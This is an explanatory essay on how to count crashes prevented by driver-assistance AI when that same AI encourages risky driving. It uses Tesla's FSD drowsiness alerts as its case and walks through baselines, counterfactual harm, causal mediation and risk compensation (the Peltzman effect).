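# Counting harms an AI prevented when it also enabled the risky behavior

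## The problem: rescue from a danger the system helped create

Some artificial-intelligence systems reduce the harm from a risky activity but also lead people to do more of it, or to do it when they are less fit to. Driver assistance is the standard example. Software that keeps a car in its lane can save a driver who nods off, but it can also be the reason the driver chose to drive home exhausted. Anyone measuring such a system's safety has to decide what to record when it prevents a crash on a drive it encouraged. Chatbots, coding tools and medical software raise the same question, but it is easiest to see in cars. People have already taken most of the possible positions on it in a dispute over two short messages in Tesla's software.

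### Two messages in a software update

On September 11, 2025, a hacker who examines Tesla's software updates and posts on X as greentheonly pointed out two new alerts in version 2025.32.3. CleanTechnica's *Tesla Now Recommends Sleepy Drivers Try FSD* (2025) reproduces the post. If the car drifted out of its lane, the driver saw "Lane drift detected. Let FSD assist so you can stay focused." If the driver showed signs of sleepiness, the message was "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD." According to the news site Drive Tesla Canada, the cabin camera or the lane sensors trigger these alerts when someone is driving by hand.

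FSD stands for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a Tesla product that steers, brakes and accelerates toward a destination on any type of road, including through intersections and roundabouts. The *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* page of the Model 3 owner's manual requires "a fully attentive driver" who is ready to take over at any moment, and states that "You are driving Model 3 at all times." So the drowsiness message recommended FSD to drivers who, by Tesla's own rules, were not alert enough to use it.

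The manual also documents an older, different response to a sleepy driver. Tesla's *Driver Drowsiness Warning*, in a copy on the company's Chinese website, describes an alert that sounds a warning and displays "Take a break". The accompanying text suggests stopping to rest. The alert works only above 65 km/h, after at least ten minutes of driving, and with self-driving off. If the September software worked the same way, a driver who followed the new advice and turned on FSD would have lost the drowsiness warning, although FSD has its own attention checks.

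There is good evidence that the messages were in the code, but weaker evidence that drivers saw them. WIRED reported the messages later that September but could not find one on a car's screen. Landymore's *Tesla Tells Sleepy Drivers to Switch to Its Self-Driving Mode* reports that owners had begun to notice them on the screen, but it shows no example. InsideEVs' *‘Tessie Always Got My Back’* describes a "purported screenshot" from X with the lane-drift wording. Even if genuine, that screenshot would not show that drivers saw the drowsiness message, which is the more troubling of the two.

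The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), still raised concerns with Tesla. Topka (2025), who directs its Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to the company and asked for a response by September 30. She objected that the function promotes FSD to someone who is "drowsy or otherwise impaired", encourages drivers to rely too much on a system that automates only part of the driving, and implies that the car can operate safely without continuous monitoring. She also asked whether Tesla still stood by its manual, and whether the function was related to an August 8 statement that a coming update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

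Landymore quotes two researchers who made a related complaint to WIRED. Alexandra Mueller, who studies driver assistance at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, said Tesla was giving "a series of conflicting instructions" and that taking away more of a drowsy driver's physical involvement seemed "extremely counterproductive". Charlie Klauer of the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute warned that giving a tired person less to do could backfire. If they are right, the system can add to the danger during the trip by making a sleepy driver sleepier, whether or not it also affects who decides to drive.

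The two messages should be considered separately, though. A year later Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, raised them in a letter to the transportation secretary. *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (Office of Raja Krishnamoorthi, 2026) quotes the letter's distinction between an alert driver who drifts for a moment and a driver the car has already detected as drowsy. FSD depends on the driver's supervision, which an alert driver can still provide but a drowsy one may not be able to.

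### What the car does and what the driver still has to do

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0, the human does all the sustained driving, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency. At Level 1, software controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, called partial automation, software controls both while a human supervises at all times. FSD (Supervised), General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise are Level 2 systems. According to NHTSA's description, which the Center for Auto Safety reproduces, the driver of a Level 2 car must intervene as necessary and "remains fully responsible at all times".

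From Level 3 up, the software also takes over watching the road. A Level 3 car drives itself under limited conditions but may prompt the human to take over. A Level 4 car, such as a driverless taxi, needs no human driver within the area or conditions it was designed for, and a Level 5 car would need none anywhere.

A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 2 car removes one of its two safeguards, whereas the safety of a driverless taxi doesn't depend on its passenger staying awake. InsideEVs' *Man Goes On Road Trip In Tesla* acknowledges that driver assistance can reduce workload and help avoid errors, but adds that these benefits assume a human who "remains firmly in the loop".

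Automatic emergency braking is much narrower. It does nothing for almost the whole trip, then brakes hard when a collision is close. Gear Live's *Tesla’s FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You’re the One Driving* (2026) explains that this covers many crashes but does not help when the only way out is to the side. In September 2026, Tesla announced a feature for those cases. While a person is driving by hand, FSD can switch itself on and steer around an obstacle if braking may not be enough. According to Tesla's release notes, FSD can also switch itself on when the software classifies the driver as heavily distracted. A year earlier, the code had only suggested FSD to a struggling driver, but the new feature can activate it without the driver's response.

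Driver monitoring is supposed to keep the human supervising. In Tesla's version, a cabin camera checks whether the driver is attentive, and the screen shows a warning when the driver repeatedly looks away. If the driver ignores a series of escalating warnings, FSD shuts off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla calls a "strikeout". If the driver still does not take the wheel, the car sounds a chime, turns on its flashers and pulls over. Five strikeouts suspend FSD for a week, though each one lapses if the driver goes three and a half days without another.

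Monitoring can wake a driver up, and it can also make FSD useless to somebody who hopes to sleep on the way home. How well it stops people from using FSD this way affects how many tired people count on the car. Some drivers have told NBC News that they evaded the camera by wearing sunglasses or covering it.

### Why nobody observes a prevented crash

Suppose a driver sees the drowsiness message at one in the morning, turns on FSD and dozes off. The car then brakes in time to avoid a stopped truck. Should an evaluation record a harm prevented, a harm risked, or both?

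Prevented crashes are hard to count partly because they leave no wreckage, injuries or insurance claims. Any claim that the system prevented a crash depends on what would have happened without it. Investigators can support such a claim with crash records from similar drivers who lacked the system, or with a simulation of the same moment, but they cannot repeat the actual drive with the system removed.

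The system can also be wrong about whether a driver is in danger. MobileSyrup's *New Tesla notification suggests drowsy drivers use Full Self-Driving* (2025) mentions a user whose car flagged a change in road material as lane drift. If that driver had turned on FSD and arrived safely, a careless tally could have counted the trip as a rescue even though the driver was never in danger.

For the driver with the truck ahead, the missing information includes what the driver would have done earlier without FSD. The driver might have carried on by hand, half asleep, in which case the software made a bad trip safer. If a message had said "Take a break", the driver might have obeyed it and slept at a rest stop, in which case the suggestion to use FSD kept a drowsy driver on the road. Or the driver might have stayed at work until morning or taken a bus, and gone by car only because the car could do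 most of the driving. The car's data would show the same braking in all three cases. The cases differ in their baseline, which is the alternative course of events with which we compare the actual one.

The last possibility is plausible. InsideEVs describes a TikTok video by a registered nurse, apparently dozing in her Tesla, with a caption that thanks the car and asks "how tf was I gunna drive home after that nightshift". She later said her eyes were open. A joking caption is weak evidence about what she would have done without FSD, and she may well have driven home anyway. But if the caption is literally true, the system made the trip possible.

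### Rates and totals

Safety figures for cars are usually rates, such as crashes per million miles. A rate measures how dangerous each mile or trip is, but the total harm also depends on how many miles or trips there are.

In a hypothetical town, tired workers make 1,000 late-night drives a month and have two crashes. Driver assistance then halves the risk to one crash per 1,000 drives. If people drive as much as before, this prevents one crash a month. But if the workers trust the cars enough to stop sleeping at the workplace or sharing taxis, and make 3,000 late-night drives a month instead, the town has three crashes a month. That is 50% more than before, even though each drive is half as risky.

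Someone who takes the 3,000 drives as given can report, as a third figure, that the system prevents three crashes a month, even though crashes in the town have gone up. At the old risk, those drives would have produced six crashes, but only three happened.

Publicity about the rate can affect the total. In a letter to NHTSA disputing Tesla's safety statistics, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) argues that marketing FSD as far safer than human driving may shape how drivers use it.

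This problem doesn't arise with a system that only rescues. Emergency braking comes close when the driver hardly knows it is there and doesn't drive differently because of it. The crashes it stops would have happened without it, so the rate and the total fall together. A system that only harms is just as easy to score. Gear Live describes cases of FSD swerving when nothing is there, and says that if the new feature wrongly steers a car into the next lane while a person is driving, that is "a crash the car caused". The driver was in no danger until the software acted, so there is no rescue to count against the crash.

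The drowsy driver on FSD fits neither description, because the system may have helped create the danger and also prevented the harm, sometimes within the same minute.

### Three answers

One argument for counting the rescue is that the driver is already tired and on the road, and from then on the car either prevents the crash or doesn't. Teslarati's *Tesla hacker finds lifesaving FSD suggestions in 2025.32.3* takes roughly this view. It calls the messages potentially lifesaving and predicts far less driving by distracted or exhausted people, while granting that FSD still needs supervision. This kind of evaluation produces counted saves, which are events recorded as harms the system prevented, given the behavior that actually took place. Engineers have good reason to want that number because it shows whether the braking and steering work when someone needs them. But the number also rises when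 more tired people drive, as in the town with 3,000 drives.

Another answer is to ignore individual rescues and count only the change in total harm. An owner on the Cybertruck Owners Club forum defended the messages on this ground, arguing that most people would not pull over and sleep just because the car suggested it, so the safest suggestion is whichever one leads to "the least accidents and deaths, taking all factors into consideration". That standard is sound, but it does not by itself favor the messages. The result depends on how many drivers would have stopped, how many set out only because they had FSD, and how much safer a drowsy person is with it on. In the same thread, CWiley questioned the last premise, asking how engaging FSD would help a drowsy driver stay focused. Nobody in the exchange had figures. Applying the standard requires knowing which drivers would otherwise have stayed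 off the road, and a car's logs do not contain that information.

The remaining answer is to count the danger against the maker, whatever the car does afterwards. It rests on the idea of foreseeable misuse, which is use that breaks the instructions but that the maker could reasonably have expected. Shepardson (2026), in *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*, reports Krishnamoorthi's demand that regulators make sure manufacturers have adequate safeguards against it. A maker whose camera has just detected drowsiness can hardly claim that the misuse was unexpected. Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos* argues that a car that detects drowsiness should pull over, and that Tesla has designed its monitoring around keeping the feature on.

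Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, is a precedent of sorts. In its closing summary on the system, NHTSA cites evidence of weak driver engagement and notes that Tesla acknowledged in a December 2023 recall filing that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

People who hold the maker responsible also object that the software gets credit for rescues while the driver gets blamed for crashes. In a Reddit post quoted by CleanTechnica, a user imagines Tesla telling sleepy drivers to use FSD and then, after a crash, telling them it was their job to take over.

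Blaming the maker is compatible with counting the rescue. An engineer can log a successful stop while a regulator objects to the message that came before it. Blaming the maker also doesn't show whether more or fewer people got hurt. A company that expects blame for every tired driver it assists might respond with stricter monitoring, or it might withdraw the assistance and leave people who would have driven tired anyway without that protection.

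## What counts as a harm prevented: baselines and arithmetic

The harm a system prevented is the baseline harm minus the harm that actually occurred. An analyst has to choose the baseline and then estimate it. The same year of driving can look like a success or a failure depending on which baseline the analyst chooses.

Government economists face this choice whenever they assess a new rule. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2024), in its *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses*, tells them to compare the world with the rule to "the way the world would evolve" without it, rather than to the world before the rule. If crashes were already falling when a carmaker launched its driver assistance, a before-and-after comparison would credit the software with a decline that would have happened anyway. The EPA also asks analysts to count what people do in response to a rule. A vehicle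 emissions standard can make cars cheaper to run, so people may drive more. The analysis should include the effect of those extra miles on road safety, even though the rule is about pollution.

### A thousand tired people

Suppose 1,000 people finish work exhausted one night. Without driver assistance, 200 of them drive home and the other 800 find a bed nearby or take the bus. Each tired drive has a 1% chance of ending in a crash, so there are 2 crashes on average. If everyone has a car with driver assistance, the risk per drive falls to 0.4%, but 500 more people drive because the trip now seems manageable. That makes 700 drives and an average of 2.8 crashes.

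The numbers are made up, and the real risk of a single tired drive is far lower. The example also assumes that people who stay off the road come to no harm. In symbols, exposure rises from e0 = 200 drives to e1 = 700, while the risk per drive falls from p0 = 1% to p1 = 0.4%.

An engineer who studies the 700 assisted drives will find that the system works. At a 1% risk, those drives would have produced 7 crashes, and only 2.8 happened, which makes 4.2 counted saves. Yet there were 0.8 more crashes than there would have been without the system. Both figures are correct. Of the 4.2 saves, 1.2 (200 × 0.6%) were among people who would have driven anyway and are now safer. The other 3.0 (500 × 0.6%) were among people on trips the system enabled. Without it, they would have been asleep or on a bus, so there would have been no crashes to prevent.

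### Four baselines

The 4.2 and the 0.8 come from different baselines, and two more are in common use.

| Baseline | Crashes in the baseline | Result for the system (2.8 crashes) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behavior without the system | 7.0 | 4.2 fewer | Does the software protect people who are already on the road? |
| No system at all | 2.0 | 0.8 more | Are there fewer crashes because the system exists? |
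| Same system with stricter safeguards | 1.0 | 1.8 more | Could the maker have offered a safer design? |
| Next best product | 3.5 | 0.7 fewer | Is this product safer than what people would use instead? |

Holding behavior fixed makes sense for an engineer choosing between two versions of lane-keeping software that drivers can't tell apart, because the choice won't change who drives. But it is the wrong baseline for a claim that the product makes people safer, because it assumes that 500 people who would not have driven home exhausted without help would have done so anyway.

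For that claim, the baseline has to be a world without the system. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes this approach to large language models, the software behind chatbots. It first uses historical frequencies, case studies and expert review to estimate the risk without these models, then works out how much risk their use adds.

The baseline with stricter safeguards compares the system with a safer design. Say the maker adds a camera that detects sleepy drivers and refuses to assist them for long. Once people learn this, only 250 of the 1,000 drive, at the same 0.4% risk, which gives 1.0 crash. A regulator who knew only that the unmonitored system adds 0.8 crashes might want to ban it. But the monitored version halves the crashes that would happen with no system, so a ban on all assistance would lose that reduction. The problem is the design of the unmonitored version,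 which leads to 1.8 more crashes than the monitored one.

A system can pass the no-system test and still fail this comparison. If the unmonitored version had drawn only 400 drivers, there would have been 1.6 crashes, fewer than the 2.0 with no system but more than the 1.0 with the monitored version. The comparison holds only if the maker could really build and sell the monitored version, and if drivers didn't defeat the camera. Counting saves ranks the unmonitored version higher, with 4.2 saves to the monitored version's 1.5 (250 × 0.6%), even though it has nearly three times the crashes.

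The next best product is a natural baseline for a buyer comparing two cars. In the table, a rival's system draws the same 700 people but leaves them with a 0.5% risk, so switching to this maker's car prevents 0.7 crashes. The comparison is a much weaker defense of selling the product at all. If two makers sell identical systems and each would lose its customers to the other by withdrawing, neither has any effect on crashes when measured against its rival, even though together they add 0.8.

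AI companies already reason this way about their most capable models when they assess marginal risk, the difference in risk relative to some baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. A company might relax its protections if a rival had released a similar model with weaker ones, reasoning that this would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues object that a rival's model is hard to judge from outside, and that accident risks, such as bad health advice, probably grow with the number of users. They also find the practice odd by the standards of other industries, since it is hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept lower safety because a competitor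 has killed more people.

The problem grows when every developer uses a baseline that includes risk from its competitors. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that if companies took into account the risk from systems they expect competitors to build, each might behave recklessly partly because it expected the others to. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes how a baseline that includes the riskiest models already on the market can make each new model look acceptable while the total risk becomes unacceptable. It also finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likewise reports that the organizations have no shared baseline.

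An evaluation can use several baselines if it reports the results for each separately. EPA recommends more than one when analysts cannot agree on a single reasonable description of the world without the rule, and it warns against combining results from different baselines. One reason to add a baseline is uncertainty about how well people obey existing rules. EPA normally assumes full compliance, but asks for a partial-compliance comparison if the difference could matter much. It matters a great deal here, because an analyst who assumed that everyone obeyed the owner's manual would find no drowsy drivers using Tesla's FSD, and therefore no enabled trips.

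### The arithmetic of enabled trips

Let net benefit be the number of crashes without the system minus the number with it. (It is the net effect with the sign reversed, so a positive number is good news.)

Net benefit = e0p0 − e1p1

Adding and subtracting e1p0, the crashes that would have happened if all the assisted drives had been unassisted, gives

Net benefit = e1(p0 − p1) − (e1 − e0)p0

The term e1(p0 − p1) is the counted saves, and (e1 − e0)p0 is the enabled exposure multiplied by the unassisted risk. For the tired workers, subtracting the second from the first gives 4.2 − 5.0 = −0.8. Counted saves therefore belong in the calculation only if the analyst also subtracts the harm expected from the enabled trips at the full 1% risk.

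The same total can be grouped differently:

Net benefit = e0(p0 − p1) − (e1 − e0)p1

Here the system gets credit only for protecting the 200 people who would have driven anyway, which prevents 1.2 crashes, and it is charged for the 2.0 crashes that happen on the enabled trips. The result is again −0.8. An analyst can't combine the larger credit with the smaller charge. That would give 4.2 − 2.0, an apparent benefit of 2.2 crashes prevented in a town where crashes went up. The error is easy to make because the 4.2 comes from the engineers and the 2.0 looks like a fair count of crashes on enabled trips. EPA warns against this kind of mixing.

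Another advantage of the second grouping is that it doesn't require estimating how dangerous the enabled trips would have been without assistance, which is hard to know for drives that nobody would have made. Suppose the 500 extra drivers are so exhausted that their crash risk would be 2% driving by hand, and the system still lowers it to 0.4%. Counted saves rise from 4.2 to 9.2 and the charge for the enabled trips rises from 5.0 to 10.0, but the town has the same 2.8 crashes as before. A maker can therefore report more saves because its product attracts people who are less fit to drive.

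For the system to help, e1p1 has to be smaller than e0p0, or

e1/e0 < p0/p1

The ratio p0/p1 is the break-even point for the increase in driving. In the example, assistance makes each drive 2.5 times safer, so the system prevents crashes overall as long as fewer than 500 people drive. But 700 people drive, 3.5 times as many as would without assistance, so crashes rise. Only 1,000 people are tired that night, so driving can increase by a factor of 5 at most, and any system that brought the risk per drive below 0.2% would reduce crashes even if all of them drove. With weaker protection, whether crashes rise or fall depends on how many more people drive.

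Public-health researchers have used similar arithmetic for smoking and illegal drugs. The National Academies' *Principles of Harm Reduction*, a chapter of a 2001 report on safer tobacco products, takes a formula from the drug-policy researchers Robert MacCoun and Peter Reuter in which total harm equals harmfulness per use times intensity per user times prevalence of use. Harmfulness corresponds to the risk per drive, and the other two factors make up exposure. According to the chapter, the three factors are not independent, since a less harmful product may attract new users, bring back old ones or discourage people from quitting. It concludes that theory alone usually can't establish in advance whether a measure reduces harm. The break-even ratio can't establish this either, but it shows how large the increase in use would have to be to cancel the benefit.

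### Harm and benefit to particular people

Two systems can have the same net benefit even if only one of them harms people who would have been fine without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives a medical example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both leave 80% of patients alive, compared with 50% without treatment. The first treatment kills nobody, but half of the people killed by the second, a tenth of all patients, would have recovered without treatment.

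Richens and colleagues measure harm as how much better off a person would have been under a default action, and benefit as how much worse off they would have been. They prove that the gain in expected welfare over the default equals expected benefit minus expected harm. A treatment with a benefit of 40 percentage points and a harm of 10 therefore has the same 30-point gain as a treatment with a benefit of 30 and no harm.

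To apply this framework to the tired workers, we assume that assistance never causes a crash the driver would have avoided by hand. If the default is "no system", the benefit is the 1.2 crashes prevented among people who would have driven anyway, and the harm is the 2.0 crashes among people who would have stayed off the road. The 3.0 crashes prevented on enabled trips are not a benefit, since those people would have got through the night safely without the system. If the default is the same drive without assistance, all 4.2 crashes prevented count as benefits and there is no harm.

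So the definition makes the choice of default explicit but leaves that choice to whoever applies it. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a related definition in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* and accept that the default may depend on context and that people may disagree about it. They consider this an advantage, which seems right. Most of the argument over a drowsy driver's rescue is about which default to use, and a formula that hid the default would obscure that disagreement without resolving it.

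### Splitting the total effect

The system affects crashes both by making each drive safer and by changing how many drives there are. Statisticians call the general method for separating such contributions causal mediation analysis, because part of the effect passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator. *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects* (Robins and Greenland, 1992) addresses the problem in epidemiology. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) illustrates it by asking what fraction of the effect of quitting smoking on heart attacks comes through a pathway that does not involve high blood pressure.

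The computer scientist Judea Pearl extended the approach in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013), a paper from 2001. The paper defines the total effect as the full difference in outcome when the treatment changes. The natural direct effect is the difference when the treatment changes but the mediator stays at the level it would have had without treatment. The natural indirect effect is the difference when nobody gets the treatment but the mediator moves to the level it would have reached with treatment.

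For the tired drivers the treatment is the system and the mediator is the number of drives. Four combinations are possible, with these crashes:

| | 200 drives | 700 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Without the system (1% risk) | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| With the system (0.4% risk) | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The total effect is +0.8, from 2.0 crashes to 2.8, but how it splits into a direct part and a part through behavior depends on whether the risk or behavior changes first. If the risk changes first, crashes fall from 2.0 to 0.8 and then rise to 2.8, so the direct part is −1.2 and the part through behavior is +2.0. If behavior changes first, crashes rise from 2.0 to 7.0 and then fall to 2.8, so the part through behavior is +5.0 and the direct part is −4.2. *Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) gives both versions in general form, and neither is more correct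 than the other.

The order matters because crashes are risk multiplied by exposure. Making each drive safer prevents more crashes when more people drive, and an extra drive adds fewer crashes on average when each drive is safer. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an extreme example of such an interaction from Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then has to work with them to fight the disease. Neither the drug nor the proteins do anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero even though the patient gets better.

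For the tired drivers, Pearl's two natural effects add up to −1.2 + 5.0 = 3.8, but the total also includes an interaction of −3.0. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* calls this the mediated interaction in describing a method by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. It reflects the same 3.0 saves on enabled trips. There is no neutral way to assign these saves to one part or the other, because they exist only because the system both brought those people onto the road and protected them there.

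An evaluation that reports 4.2 counted saves in effect applies the protection after people change their behavior, while one that reports 1.2 applies it before. Pearl illustrates a practical use for the smaller number with a drug that gives patients headaches, which they treat with aspirin that also affects the disease. If the manufacturer wants to know whether the drug would still work without the headaches, it needs the natural direct effect. The equivalent here is a system that protects drivers equally well but tempts nobody new onto the road. It would reduce crashes from 2.0 to 0.8, and the monitored version comes close, with 1.0.

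### Averaging the two orders

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average the results from both. Lloyd Shapley, a mathematician and economist, proposed the general rule in 1953 for dividing what a group produces together. Each member's share is the average of what they add in every possible order of joining. For the tired drivers, the direct part is the average of −1.2 and −4.2, which is −2.7. The part through behavior is the average of +2.0 and +5.0, which is +3.5. The two parts add up to the total effect of +0.8.

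Giving each side half of the 3.0 disputed saves is reasonable if an evaluator needs a single figure for each part and wants to treat the two changes alike. But no group of drivers had 2.7 fewer crashes, and there is no possible version of the town in which behavior alone added 3.5. The split also depends on what the evaluator lists as a cause. Listing the maker's advertising separately can change the shares, even though the crashes are the same.

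The average also doesn't determine who is responsible. The −2.7 and the +3.5 are both consequences of releasing the system, though a maker might want to take credit for the first and attribute the second to drivers, who chose to get in the car. Whether the maker is responsible for a choice it made more attractive is a moral and legal question. When the baseline is the monitored version, the order of the calculation doesn't matter. Both designs have a 0.4% risk per drive, so the whole difference of 1.8 crashes comes from the extra 450 drives.

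### Measuring the parts

The total effect is easier to measure, in principle. Researchers could give the system to randomly chosen towns, withhold it from others and count crashes. They would see 2.0 crashes without the system and 2.8 with it. But they couldn't tell which 200 of the 700 assisted drivers would have driven anyway. If those 200 had a risk of only 0.2% with the system and the other 500 had 0.48%, there would still be 2.8 crashes, but the system would have prevented 1.6 crashes among those 200 instead of 1.2. Robins and Greenland showed that, in general, randomizing only the treatment does not separate direct from indirect effects, even when each participant spends time both with and without it.

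Vaccine researchers have the same difficulty, because people may see more of others once they feel protected. In *Natural direct effects of vaccines and post-vaccination behaviour*, Gonçalves, Olliaro and colleagues (2026) work through a hypothetical vaccine that raises the share of people with many social contacts from 30% to 70%. The vaccine cuts disease by 32.5% overall, but would have cut it by 42.5% if behavior had stayed as it was without vaccination. A trial in which participants know whether they got the vaccine can measure the overall figure. Estimating the 42.5% figure requires a cross-world assumption, which is an assumption about how a person's outcome under vaccination relates to the behavior the same person would have shown without it. Researchers have to assume this relationship because no experiment observes both for the same person at the same time.

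*Distinguishing immunological and behavioral effects of vaccination* (Stensrud, Nevo and Obolski, 2023) describes a more elaborate trial that could separate the two effects. Researchers would randomly give people a vaccine or a placebo and, independently, tell them that they had received one or the other. Comparing people who got the same message isolates the biological effect, and comparing people who got the same injection isolates the effect of believing oneself protected. Researchers have used this design for nicotine, alcohol and caffeine. Stensrud and colleagues know of no vaccine trial that has used it, and they consider such a trial ethically problematic because people falsely told they are protected may take risks. The equivalent for cars would be telling exhausted drivers that a disabled system was working. Stensrud and colleagues suggest instead asking participants in an ordinary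 blinded trial which injection they think they received. Their answers can replace the deception if no unmeasured factor affects both what people guess and whether they get infected. This will not work for lane-keeping, because drivers can feel the car steer.

Sometimes researchers can estimate only the direct effect. Etievant and colleagues (2026), in *Using NonTargeted HPV Infections in Studies with Risk Compensation*, study vaccines against some strains of human papillomavirus, a sexually transmitted infection. Strains that the vaccine does not target spread in the same way, so infections with them reflect sexual behavior. Researchers can use these infections to estimate the vaccine's biological effect on the strains it does target, even if vaccinated women take more risks. They still can't estimate the total effect, because they lack data on how the women behaved before vaccination. Similarly,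 a carmaker with only its cars' logs may know quite precisely how well its software protects a driver without knowing whether the software has made crashes more or less common.

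## Risk compensation and the Peltzman effect

In the example of the tired workers, more people drove because their cars protected them. Gibson and Crooks described this kind of response in 1938. They argued that better brakes alone wouldn't make driving safer, because a driver soon learns how quickly the car can stop and then leaves the same relative margin as before. Vrolix (2006) quotes them at the start of *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, a long review of the research that followed.

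Risk compensation means taking more risk because one is, or feels, better protected. In a 2000 lecture on injury prevention, James Hedlund described it as the theory that people "use up" extra safety through riskier actions. Most researchers accept that this sometimes happens but disagree about how much of the extra safety people use up.

### Peltzman's driver

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, stronger windshields, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels in new cars. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman published a study of how these rules had affected road deaths. Keeler (1993), in *Highway Safety, Economic Behavior, and Driving Environment*, traces the idea behind the study to Lester Lave and W. E. Weber in 1970 and credits Peltzman with thinking it through more fully.

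In Peltzman's model, drivers give up some safety to get something else they want, such as a shorter trip or the thrill of going fast. He called this driving intensity. More of it means a greater chance of death, but a seat belt reduces the added risk because a crash at any given speed is less likely to kill. People usually choose more of something when they have to give up less to get it, so drivers who wear seat belts are likely to drive more intensely.

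Suppose a driver has 60 miles to go and values time at $18 an hour. Expected loss is the chance of an injury multiplied by its cost in dollars. The losses in this table are invented.

| Change in speed | Value of time saved | Added expected loss, no device | Added expected loss, with device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to 65 mph | $1.38 | $1.00 | $0.80 |
| 65 to 70 mph | $1.19 | $1.30 | $1.04 |
| 70 to 75 mph | $1.03 | $1.70 | $1.36 |

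Without a safety device, the driver goes 65, because speeding up to 70 would add $1.30 in expected loss and gain only $1.19. A device that cuts the expected loss by a fifth at every speed lowers that $1.30 to $1.04, so the driver now goes 70, though going 75 still isn't worth it.

Say the whole trip at 65 had an expected loss of $13.00 before the device. If the driver had stayed at 65, the device would have cut the loss to $10.40, or by 20%. At 70 the loss is $11.44, which is 12% lower than at the start. The driver ends up both faster and safer, though not as safe as the engineers predicted. (Whether the extra speed counts as a benefit is a separate question about values.)

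Pedestrians have no such device, so if the danger to them grows in proportion to the driver's extra risk-taking, it rises by 10%. If the model is right, safety equipment should be followed by more crashes, more deaths among people outside the car, and somewhat fewer deaths inside it. The model doesn't predict the size of the response, which depends on what drivers want and how much they want it.

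Drivers can respond to safer cars by taking risks other than speeding. According to Vrolix, Orr broadened the idea in 1982 to include letting teenagers drive, going out in dangerous weather, and driving tired or drunk. A worker who drives home exhausted because they expect the car to help is an example.

### The offset share

The Peltzman effect is the loss of part or all of a safety measure's expected benefit through risk compensation. The offset share expresses the loss as a fraction:

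Offset share = 1 − observed gain / expected gain

The device in the example should have cut the driver's risk by 20% but cut it by only 12%, so the offset share is 1 − 12/20, or 40%. Expected loss fell to 88% of its old level, but with unchanged driving it would have fallen to 80%. Since 0.88/0.80 is 1.10, a 10% increase in risk-taking was enough to offset 40% of the gain.

The driver would have to take 25% more risk to cancel the gain completely, because the break-even ratio, p0/p1, is 1 / 0.80 = 1.25. If the driver takes more risk than that, the offset share is over 100% and the driver is in more danger than before. For the tired workers, whose crashes rose by 40% when they should have fallen by 60%, the offset share was 167%.

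The formula depends on an estimate of the expected gain, which can be wrong. If engineers predict a 20% gain and the device delivers 12% with no change in how people drive, the formula still gives an offset share of 40%. A smaller gain than expected is therefore weak evidence of risk compensation unless researchers also see a change in behavior, or a sign of one such as more pedestrian deaths.

### What became of Peltzman's finding

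Engineering studies at the time implied that US road deaths would have been 20% higher without the new equipment. Peltzman checked this using data from 1947 to 1972. He estimated how death rates before the rules had varied with income, alcohol, young drivers, speed, the cost of accidents and a time trend. He then projected that relationship forward and compared the projection with actual death rates.

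Peltzman was most confident of his finding that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). If the equipment was as good as the engineers thought, drivers must have been taking about 20% more risk. The breakdown also fitted his model, with fewer deaths inside cars, more deaths among pedestrians and motorcyclists, and more crashes that damaged only property. In a second study that December, *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, Peltzman (1975) was more cautious and found the evidence "broadly consistent" with some increase in risk-taking.

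This method depends on the projection. If deaths without the rules would have been higher than Peltzman projected, the rules saved lives that his comparison missed. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* challenges the projection, reporting that his equations for changes over time were unstable when reconstructed, which makes them useless for prediction. It adds that some of his variables were arbitrary, that he left out important factors, and that his comparisons between places disagreed with his comparisons over time.

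Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, objected to how Peltzman combined different kinds of deaths, since a motorcyclist who dies in a single-vehicle crash was not killed by a belted driver taking more risks. When Robertson analyzed cars and motorcycles separately and removed what he considered distorting proxy variables, the regulations appeared to have reduced deaths, with no sign of riskier driving. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and also found little or no offset.

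In *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, Crandall and Graham (1984) extended the data to 1981 and added variables such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. Pedestrian and cyclist deaths seemed to rise with regulation, but by far too little to offset the lives saved in cars.

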